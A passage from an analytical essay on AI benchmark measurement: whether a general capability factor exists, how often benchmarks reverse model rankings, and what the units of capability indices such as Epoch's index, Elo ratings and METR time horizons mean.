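| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor with 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component with 90% of the variance |
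| Zhu | 96 | 12 | first component with 79% of the variance |

Zhu also tested how well one number predicts scores on benchmarks left out of it. For each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, Zhu predicted the systems' scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Several factors predicted better than one number with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. One number therefore summarizes these scores well, though it probably misses something.

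### The same rankings can give different factors

Kearns shows that whether one factor dominates can depend on how the scores are spaced. The analysis used the success rates of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the models' size, and built a "structured capabilities model" to separate size from ability. It allows an AI model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) to influence several abilities, and relates those abilities to success rates by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

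The curve seems to have made most of the difference. When Kearns used it without any information about size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. But applying the curve amounts to transforming each task's success rates by an increasing function, which doesn't change how the models rank on any task. If success rates measure ability only on an ordinal scale, then "one factor dominates" is not a meaningful statement. A similar transformation had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 91.8%.

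### Time and size

Any two things that improve over time will be correlated if we pool data from many years. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among the systems of any one year, but both rise from year to year. If this trend contributes four times as much variance to each ability as everything else does, the abilities correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 across all the years. If twelve benchmarks all had this correlation with each other, the first component would account for 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found. Yet among the systems of a single year, a system's score on one benchmark would not help predict its scores on the others.

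In real data, the trend over time is strong but explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had complete results on five main benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. The trend alone would produce correlations between 0.47 and 0.72, but the actual correlations averaged 0.82. After Krakauer removed the trend, they still averaged 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

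Zhu's adjustment for release date lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change is wide, from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Time probably accounts for some, but not all, of the general factor in both datasets.

Removing the effect of time leaves other causes of correlation in place, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost. When Kearns removed the estimated effect of size, the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size may help with every task without acting through a single ability, just as a larger budget might improve both a hospital's surgery and its food.

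Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. The analysis used four benchmarks and divided the models by release date:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The share fell from 92% to 64%, but the 64% comes from only four models. Four models with unrelated scores on four benchmarks would give an average share of about 60%, so 64% is almost no evidence of anything. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a statistical test.

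In a comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the two middle periods, the share falls from 92% to 77% between those periods. Krakauer attributes this to developers starting to specialise, but it could also have happened because the models became more alike. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and when models bunch together near the top of a benchmark, their specific strengths make up a larger part of the remaining differences, even if those strengths haven't changed.

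After subtracting the first component from the scores, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative one on another. If the remainders all had the same variance, the average correlation would be −0.25. The average is therefore uninformative, though which benchmarks stay positively correlated may still be informative.

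### Correlation without a common cause

A general factor need not cause anything, even if it remains after adjusting for time and size. Krakauer distinguishes between the general factor as a statistical regularity and as a real capacity that explains the regularity. Psychologists have proposed at least two ways the regularity could arise without such a capacity.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the sampling model in 1916. Suppose ability consists of 100 small elements, such as knowing what a percentage is or noticing the word "not", and a system's level on one element is independent of its level on the others. Each test depends on 50 elements chosen at random, and a system's score is the sum of its levels on them. Two tests then share 25 elements on average, half of what each test measures, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With many such tests, the first component explains about half of the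 variance, even though no two elements are related.

More generally, if each test draws on a fraction p of the elements, the average correlation is p. The average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data would require tests that share about four fifths of their elements. That is conceivable for AI benchmarks, since nearly all of them require a system to read English, follow instructions and answer in a particular format.

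Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, says that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. Reading helps a child learn mathematics, for example, and mathematics helps with science. Suppose two abilities have independent starting levels a and b, and each also gains half of the other's final level:

x = a + 0.5y

y = b + 0.5x

The solution is x = (4a + 2b)/3 and y = (2a + 4b)/3, so both starting levels affect both abilities. If a and b have equal variance, x and y correlate at 0.8. The starting levels are unrelated, so this correlation comes entirely from each ability improving the other.

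Under either explanation, a general score would summarise a system's results without causing them, just as a stock market index summarises share prices. It could predict those results quite well, but a developer could not improve a system by raising its "general ability", because no such ability would exist.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much of the variance in AI benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only increase this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities.

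Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict fairly unselected text from the web and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Hardy and colleagues suggest that this shared training on internet text may make language models' abilities close to one-dimensional, even after developers train them further in other ways.

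Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, since they would need such data less if every improvement carried over to everything else. But the spending doesn't settle the matter, because training on specialised data might also improve other abilities.

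Training experiments can test directly whether improvements on one benchmark carry over to others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested seven models that developers had trained with SWE-bench in mind, a benchmark of repairs to real software. On four other coding benchmarks, the models' scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Chance could easily produce that imbalance, so the result suggests that the training brought no general improvement, even within coding, rather than a general decline.

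*Vero* (2026) trained models on one of six categories of visual task at a time and tested them on all six. The effect on the other categories was often neutral or harmful. One model's score on captioning and instruction following, which formed a single category, fell by 16 to 36 points when it was trained on any other category. But training on spatial tasks raised scores on science and mathematics questions by 3.5 points for one model and 6.6 for another. Training on a mixture of all six categories removed the harm. These results are roughly what we would expect in a contingent world with some mutualism.

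*CrossEnv* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence for a general ability. It trained two small models on tasks that spanned several software environments. On average, both models improved even on the test tasks least similar to their training, and gains were not consistently larger on more similar tasks. But all the tasks were agentic, so the result shows that skills transfer within a broad category, not that a single ability underlies every kind of task.

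These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and further training on a narrow set of tasks may transfer less than the original training did. The results fit a mixture of the two worlds better than either one alone.

Epoch AI proposes a test that wouldn't require training any models. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure its questions hadn't leaked into the training data, and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. They should correlate in the deep world, but in the contingent world a task that no developer had worked on should show little or no correlation. However, outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so published benchmarks may not be a fair sample.

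Haznitrama and colleagues ran something like a small version of this test. They adapted three psychological tests, which involve completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks. This favours the deep world, though with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.97. The tests are also less unusual for models than they seem, because psychologists have written about them for decades and the training data probably includes much of that writing.

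For the part of the set that presented abstract patterns as images, the correlation with the standard benchmarks was only 0.09. That figure is just as imprecise, but if a larger sample confirms it, models' general scores barely predict how well they solve visual puzzles.

A more convincing test would use many models of similar age and size, so that differences in age or size could not produce the correlation. Researchers would still need training experiments, because a positive result could come from a single ability, from overlapping elements or from abilities that strengthen one another.

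### A population and a pair

The strictest form of the deep explanation would give an ordinal scale, because every task would rank the systems by the same underlying ability. But the size of a general factor can't show that this form is true, because it measures variance shared across a population of systems, and an ordinal scale requires every pair of systems to be comparable.

Suppose one old system scores 10 on both coding and vision, and another scores 20 on both. Two new systems, A and B, score 90 and 80 on coding, and 80 and 90 on vision, respectively. Across the four systems, the correlation is 0.98, and the first principal component explains 99% of the variance. But A is better at coding and B is better at vision, so it remains unclear which is more capable. Adding more old systems could bring the correlation even closer to 1 without changing how A and B compare.

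Two tests can also rank systems in the same order and still have a low correlation. Suppose 100 systems score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 on an easy test. A hard test ranks them in the same order, but the best system scores 100 and all the others score just above zero. The shared order supports an ordinal scale, yet the Pearson correlation is only about 0.17.

With more typical data, a high correlation does make disagreements less common. If the scores on two tests follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.9, the first component explains 95% of the variance, and the tests rank about one in seven pairs of systems in opposite orders. Disagreements are more common among systems with similar overall scores, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

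It is also unclear what population of models these studies describe. Kearns points out that developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. The results also depend on how a study treats near-copies. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which reduced the sample from 96 to 89, the first factor's share of the shared variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

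We could still rank the systems by the first component, but it is only one of many possible weighted averages, and its weights depend on which systems and benchmarks are in the data. Adding a system can change the weights and so reverse the order of two others, which violates Arrow's condition of independence. In Krakauer's data, with four benchmarks, adding a single system never turned the first component by more than 0.6 degrees. With a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees.

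## How often benchmarks disagree about which system is better

Two benchmarks disagree about systems A and B when they rank them in opposite orders. Checking for these rank reversals is the most direct test of an ordinal scale. If a reversal isn't due to measurement error, neither system dominates the other. The size of a general factor doesn't show how common reversals are, so we have to count them separately.

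### From correlations to reversals

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (15 in its description of the method) rank models. Each pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation, which is the correlation between models' positions in two rankings rather than between their scores, was 0.73.

If the scores on two benchmarks are roughly jointly normal, we can convert their rank correlation ρ into the share of system pairs that the benchmarks rank in opposite orders. The correlation between the scores is r = 2 sin(πρ/6), and the share is arccos(r)/π. With ρ = 0.73, r is about 0.75 and the share is 23%.

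| Benchmarks compared | Median rank correlation | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, such as two mathematics tests | 0.79 | 20% |
| All | 0.73 | 23% |
| Different categories | 0.68 | 25% |

Two unrelated benchmarks would disagree about which system is better for 50% of pairs of systems. Benchmarks from different categories disagree only about five percentage points more often than benchmarks from the same category, so most of the disagreement can't come from broad differences such as the one between mathematics and coding.

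Pooling models from many years raises these correlations, as it does in the factor analyses. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and its shorter account adds that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose each score is the sum of a general level, which both benchmarks share, and a part specific to the benchmark. Let the general level have three times the variance of the specific part. If we then keep only models with more similar general levels, the benchmarks agree much less, although nothing about them has changed:

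| Spread of general levels (standard deviation) | Correlation | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 23% |
| Half the original | 0.43 | 36% |
| A quarter of the original | 0.16 | 45% |

Benchmarks would disagree half the time about which of two models is better if the models had the same general level, but only about 1% of the time if their levels differed by twice the original standard deviation. Disagreements are therefore most common between close rivals, such as leading models released within a few months of each other.

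*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes in companies, includes a comparison of 11 models. The model ranked higher on LMArena, a popular leaderboard based on users' votes, was also the better forecaster of real changes in only 60% of the 55 pairs. However, the models' scores on the real changes were so close that many of these disagreements could be due to chance.

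### A leaderboard with 1.7 dimensions

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a leaderboard on which Hugging Face scored 4,576 openly available models on six benchmarks. They calculated an effective number of dimensions by squaring each principal component's share of the variance, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The result is 1 if one component has all the variance, 1.6 if two components have 75% and 25%, and 2 if two components have half each.

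The leaderboard's six scores had an effective number of 1.7, so they contain much less separate information than six unrelated scores would. BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, which corresponds to the two benchmarks ranking about 9% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. The least related pair of benchmarks that Sha and Zhao highlight had a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to opposite orders for 39% of pairs of systems.

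Even with so few dimensions, the winner depended on the weights. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights and checked how often the winner differed from the winner under equal weights:

| Random weights | Different winner |
|---|---|
| Close to equal | 12% |
| All sets of weights equally likely | 38% |
| Mostly concentrated on a few benchmarks | 63% |

When all sets of benchmark weights were equally likely, 23 models came first at least once. The model that came first when the benchmarks were weighted equally ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

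A change in the top-ranked model is weak evidence of how often typical pairs change order, because the top few of 4,576 models are bound to have similar scores. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth, but fewer than 3% of all pairs changed order.

Disagreement was much greater in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. In that subset, the mathematics benchmark and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a rank correlation of −0.64, so they would rank about 73% of model pairs in opposite orders. No weighted average of two scores with that correlation can correlate above 0.42 with both. But across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, and it stayed positive after adjusting for model size. The negative correlation may therefore be due in large part to how the 188 models came to be in the subset.

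A comparison within the full leaderboard is more informative about the strongest models, where the effective number of dimensions was 2.7, compared with 1.6 among upper-middle models. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers of the strongest models prioritized different skills in training, such as reasoning or following instructions.

### Luck and the number of questions

Some reversals would disappear if the benchmarks had more questions. Suppose two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability, the models' true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the questions are independent. Luck alone would then reverse these shares of pairs:

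| Questions on each benchmark | Pairs reversed by luck |
|---|---|
| 30 | 24% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 900 | 5% |

Two 30-question benchmarks could therefore disagree about which model is better 23% of the time, the rate implied by Epoch AI's median, even if every model had a definite place on one scale. Some well-known mathematics benchmarks are that short.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark with 899 questions, reports that it can't reliably separate models less than about two points apart. If two models near 50% answered different sets of 899 questions, the gap would have to be nearly five points to be reliable. Giving both models the same questions reduces the error, but the threshold falls to two points only if one model is right and the other wrong on no more than about 9% of the questions.

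Near-ties also affect how well other benchmarks predict the order of two models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates a model's missing scores from its scores on other benchmarks. Its method predicted the right order for 88% of model pairs that were at least two points apart. The other 12% include both the method's mistakes and reversals that no other score would have revealed.

Even benchmarks made in the same way disagree somewhat. *STRABLE* (2026) compares methods for analysing tables that contain text. It estimates that two separate collections of 54 datasets would rank about 7% of pairs of methods in opposite orders. It reports agreement as Kendall's τ, which is 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs, so a τ of 0.86 means 7% are reversed.

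### Related questions and leaderboard noise

The calculation of luck assumed that the questions were independent, but a model that fails one question because it misreads the format may fail ten others for the same reason. If 900 questions come in groups of ten, and the luck within each group correlates at 0.3, they measure a model's average only as precisely as about 243 independent questions would (900/(1 + 9 × 0.3)).

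*AI Cartography* found links of this kind in the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied. It fitted six statistical structures, including one with a general factor and a specific factor for each benchmark. In all six, some pairs of questions were more closely related than the structure could explain. Error margins that treat the questions as independent are therefore probably too narrow.

*AI Cartography* also estimated each model's general factor while adjusting for its size, training type and submitter. The new ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.66 with the official one, so about 17% of pairs of models changed order. Only one model in the top 1% stayed there, but about 90% of the models in the top 10% remained in the top 10%. The top 1% has only about 40 models, so small changes in score can easily push a model out of it.

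Not all of these changes correct errors. Differences between contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than differences between model architectures did. Contributors use different data and training methods, and these can make a model more capable. *AI Cartography* treats these differences as noise only for some questions, such as which architecture is best. Ranking by a general factor also leaves out specific skills, so a reversal can reflect a real difference in those skills.

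### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can also do well on a benchmark because its developer prepared it for that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination, in which the test questions leak into the training data. Training on relevant material makes comparisons harder to interpret, though it isn't cheating. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) points out that most developers publish no figures on contamination, so outsiders usually can't check for it.

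Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove differences in preparation. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 models on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, making 1,464 copies in all, and then gave each copy the test it had been trained for.

Average agreement between benchmarks rose from a Kendall's τ of 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of system pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, the share of reversed system pairs fell from 22.5% to 8%. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

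Giving every model the same training before a test changes what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues call the new quantity "potential", meaning how well a model can do after that training. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) compares ordinary testing to an exam for which some students happen to have studied the right material. Potential matters to a company that plans to train a model further, but someone who will use the model as it is needs to know how well it performs now. There could be an ordinal scale of potential even if there is none of current performance.

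That potential seems to belong to the models rather than come from the extra training. For models without instruction training, a ranking by how well they predicted ordinary text before the extra training agreed well with the later benchmark results (τ = 0.78). The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks are more likely to agree when models differ that much in size. But the size range can't explain why agreement improved after training, because the same models took the tests before and after. A more serious limitation is that Zhang and colleagues left out some benchmarks on which training often failed to help, which may have raised the agreement. It is also unknown whether the result holds for the leading commercial models, since outsiders can't easily train many of them.

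Preparing models in the same way also requires choosing a training dataset, and that choice can affect their scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the training dataset.

The alternative needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Before this practice, specialised versions of one mathematics model scored about 27 points higher on average than the original. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished, though some models trained on a stronger model's answers still scored higher. Differences in preparation therefore explain some, but not all, of the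 apparent differences in ability.

### Do models beat each other in cycles?

Scores on one benchmark always put systems in order, but head-to-head contests can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority votes across metrics can also create cycles, but those depend on how the metrics are combined, while a cycle in direct contests would be in the results themselves.

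Ranking systems in order requires at least weak stochastic transitivity, as defined in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). If system A beats system B at least half the time and B beats system C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time.

Models seem to meet this requirement, at least approximately, within a single kind of contest. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), 11 models debated the answers to benchmark questions, and the results for all 55 pairs contained one marginal violation. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026), eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies through discussion. The full results contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average, so a cycle in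 a small tournament may well be due to chance.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers, can put models in a consistent order without fitting a single scale. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their scores. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so A should beat C about 88% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates exactly, although the order is still A, B, C.

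*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested whether the log-odds add up in this way, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance. This rules out an exact fit at the 1% level, but no individual cycle stood out.

Part of the reason may be that related models are easier to tell apart than their scores suggest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive contests, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Near-copies differ in few respects, so the better one wins more consistently. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order, and statistical models that allow for cycles were barely better at predicting new votes. The Arena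 votes are therefore evidence against a scale with equal intervals, but not against a single ordering of the models.

Cycles may be somewhat more common on Arena than elsewhere. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) found that votes from people using ordinary apps fitted a single ranking better than Arena's votes did.

### Reversals between games

*Game Arena* found much larger disagreements between games than within them. Its poker results are in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets, won per 100 hands:

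| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings | Werewolf rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 151 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | 110 |

Eight models played all three games, which gives 28 pairs of models. Chess and Werewolf rank 7 of these pairs in opposite orders, poker and Werewolf 12, and chess and poker 13. A few of these reversals involve near-ties, but the largest are very unlikely to be luck. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of poker, and the organisers dealt every set of cards twice, swapping the players' seats the second time.

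Even within poker, the ranking depends on the measure. GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro's poor result seems to come partly from caution. It chose to put money into the pot in 55% of its hands, against 96% for GPT-5.2, and often folded hands that were worth playing. The instructions told every model to maximise its expected winnings, so the caution was a mistake. But it isn't obvious whether the model lacked an ability or just tended to play too safely.

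### Guessing when unsure

In October and November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that systems near the top of its overall index differed widely in how often they guessed on factual tests when they didn't know the answer.

Two benchmarks could rank the same two systems in opposite orders by scoring the same answers differently. Suppose systems P and Q each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. P guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 right. Q guesses on 10, gets 1 right, and declines to answer the other 30. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, P ranks higher, with 64 to Q's 61. If it also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, Q ranks higher, with 52 to P's 28.

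*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* distinguishes abilities from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. More of an ability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can. One propensity it studies is the tendency to answer when unsure. This fits the definition because guessing helps when wrong answers carry no penalty and hurts when the penalty is large.

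A low guessing rate can still depend on the ability to recognise what one doesn't know. A system that declines only questions it would have got wrong has this ability, but one that also declines many it would have got right may just be cautious. A guessing rate calculated only from the questions a system didn't answer correctly can't distinguish the two.

We could test whether a reversal between P and Q comes from a tendency to guess or a difference in ability by telling both systems how the test is scored. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. If P stops guessing and catches up with Q once it is told the penalty, the reversal came from P's tendency to guess. If P withholds some answers in response but can't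 distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, it lacks an ability that Q has.

Tendencies still matter for predicting results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* shifted the tendencies of six families of models and found that abilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either did alone. A reversal in ranking that disappears when the instructions change is not evidence that systems can't be ordered by ability, but it does affect which system does better for someone who uses the default settings.

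### How many reversals would refute an order?

Strictly, one real reversal between two tasks refutes any ordinal scale that covers both, as it would a Guttman scale. But it is hard to tell which reversals are real.

One solution is to count only clear reversals, in which A leads on one benchmark, B leads on the other, and the 95% interval for each lead excludes zero. If an order exists and A is at least as good as B on both benchmarks, a clear reversal can occur only if B takes a clear lead on one of them by luck. If the intervals are accurate and the errors on the two benchmarks are independent, this happens for at most about 2.5% of pairs on average. A share well above that would refute an ordinal scale for those two benchmarks. The threshold is higher when we look for reversals among more than two benchmarks, because there are more chances for one to occur by luck.

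The share of all reversals, clear or not, is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, luck alone would produce a share of only 5% on benchmarks with 900 independent questions, so 23% would be far too high, but it would be unremarkable on benchmarks with 30. Epoch AI's median therefore can't rule out an ordinal scale by itself.

Reversals make a scale less precise, without ruling it out, if they occur mainly between similar systems and become rarer as tests get longer or preparation more equal. Such a scale can still order systems that are far apart, but not those that are close together. The 12% of reversals that remained after Zhang and colleagues' training might be of this kind, since the researchers suggest that incomplete training or measurement error could explain them. The reversal between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is not of this kind, because more games would almost certainly confirm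 that GPT-5.2 is better at poker and Gemini 3 Pro at chess.

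## Capability indices now in use and what their units mean

GPT-5.2 is better at poker and Gemini 3 Pro is better at chess, but Epoch AI rates both on one scale, at 153.3 and 153.1 points respectively. Other organisations rate models in Elo points, as chess federations rate players, or in hours, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. People use these numbers to rank models. They also subtract them to say how far one model is ahead of another or how fast the best models are improving, which requires a scale that does more than put models in order.

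### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI computes its index from scores on 41 benchmarks, using the equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score = σ(α(C − D))

As before, C stands for capability, D for difficulty and α for the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but different slopes:

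| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 points | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point increase in the index multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so a point does not change the odds by the same factor on every benchmark.

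Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, because none of them is known in advance. Models that take two benchmarks link them. Suppose two models score 50% and 73% on an old benchmark, and 12% and 50% on a new one. The gap between them is one unit of log-odds on the old benchmark and two on the new one, so the new benchmark has twice the slope. A third model, too strong for the old benchmark, scores 88% on the new one. That puts it two units of log-odds ahead of the second model, which is the same gap in capability as between the first two. If the models came out a year apart, capability rose by the same amount each year.

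The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water to 0 and 100. These two models therefore have no error margins, and every other model's margin gives the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record, at 174 points. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. The ranking of these two models therefore depended on how much weight software engineering was given.

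Epoch AI describes the index as linear, which amounts to claiming that it is an interval scale. In theory, a jump from 100 to 110 points should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Single values have no meaning by themselves, but a change in the slope of a trend is supposed to show faster or slower progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. For example, when the index was new, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

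The index is a scale of how well models do on its benchmarks, which is not quite the same as how useful they are. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which six models, including the two at the top of the index, attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### How the curve sets the intervals

Even for performance on benchmarks, the index has equal intervals only if the logistic curve is the right one. If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark, their log-odds are about −1, 0 and 2, so the gap between the second and third models is twice the gap between the first and second. The complementary log-log curve uses log(−log(1 − p)) instead of log-odds, where p is the score. On that curve the values are −1.16, −0.37 and 0.75, and the second gap is about 1.4 times the first.

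Neither curve is exotic, and there are others:

| Curve | A situation it would suit | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | one success among many independent chances is enough | 1.4 |
| Normal | many small influences add up | 1.9 |
| Logistic | the usual default | 2.0 |
| Log-log | one error among many chances ruins the attempt | 2.7 |
| Cauchy | models sometimes fail even very easy tasks | 2.9 |

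The choice of curve can also determine whether progress appears to have sped up. If the third model scored 76% instead of 88%, the second step would be 16% larger than the first on the logistic curve and 9% smaller on the complementary log-log curve.

Different benchmarks may need different curves. Searching for a bug that has many possible fixes looks like the first row of the table, while a long calculation looks more like the fourth.

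### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from contests between two systems. If A has a rating of R and B a rating of S, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

On an Elo scale, a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis re-anchored the Elo scales of two of its benchmarks. It could do this because the zero point on these scales is a convention.

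In Game Arena, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 392 points at chess. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, Gemini 3 Pro's odds of beating GPT-5.2 at chess are about 9.5 to 1, but those odds don't apply to poker.

Elo ratings are a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rating R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400). The odds that A beats B are A's strength divided by B's. Strengths form a ratio scale, because doubling a system's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. If a system gains 100 points a year, its rating rises steadily, but its strength grows by 78% a year, so its yearly gains in strength keep increasing. Both descriptions are correct and imply the same odds.

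Elo has a clear advantage over the Epoch index because contests can test its intervals directly. Votes on Chatbot Arena, for example, fit closely but not exactly.

Even a perfect fit would give intervals only for winning a particular kind of contest. Suppose A leads B by 100 points, which gives A a 64% chance of winning a single game. A's chance of winning a best-of-three match is then 70%, which corresponds to a lead of 151 points. A lead of 400 points in single games becomes about 649 points in matches. The larger lead is therefore 4 times the smaller one in single games but 4.3 times in matches, even though the players are the same.

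Winning odds can be far from what people mean by skill. The best chess programs no longer lose to people, so their odds of winning have no obvious upper limit, but few of us would call them infinitely better at chess.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which it is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the task lengths are the average times skilled professionals took to complete the tasks, and experts estimated some of the others. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

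For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its results on about 230 tasks:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

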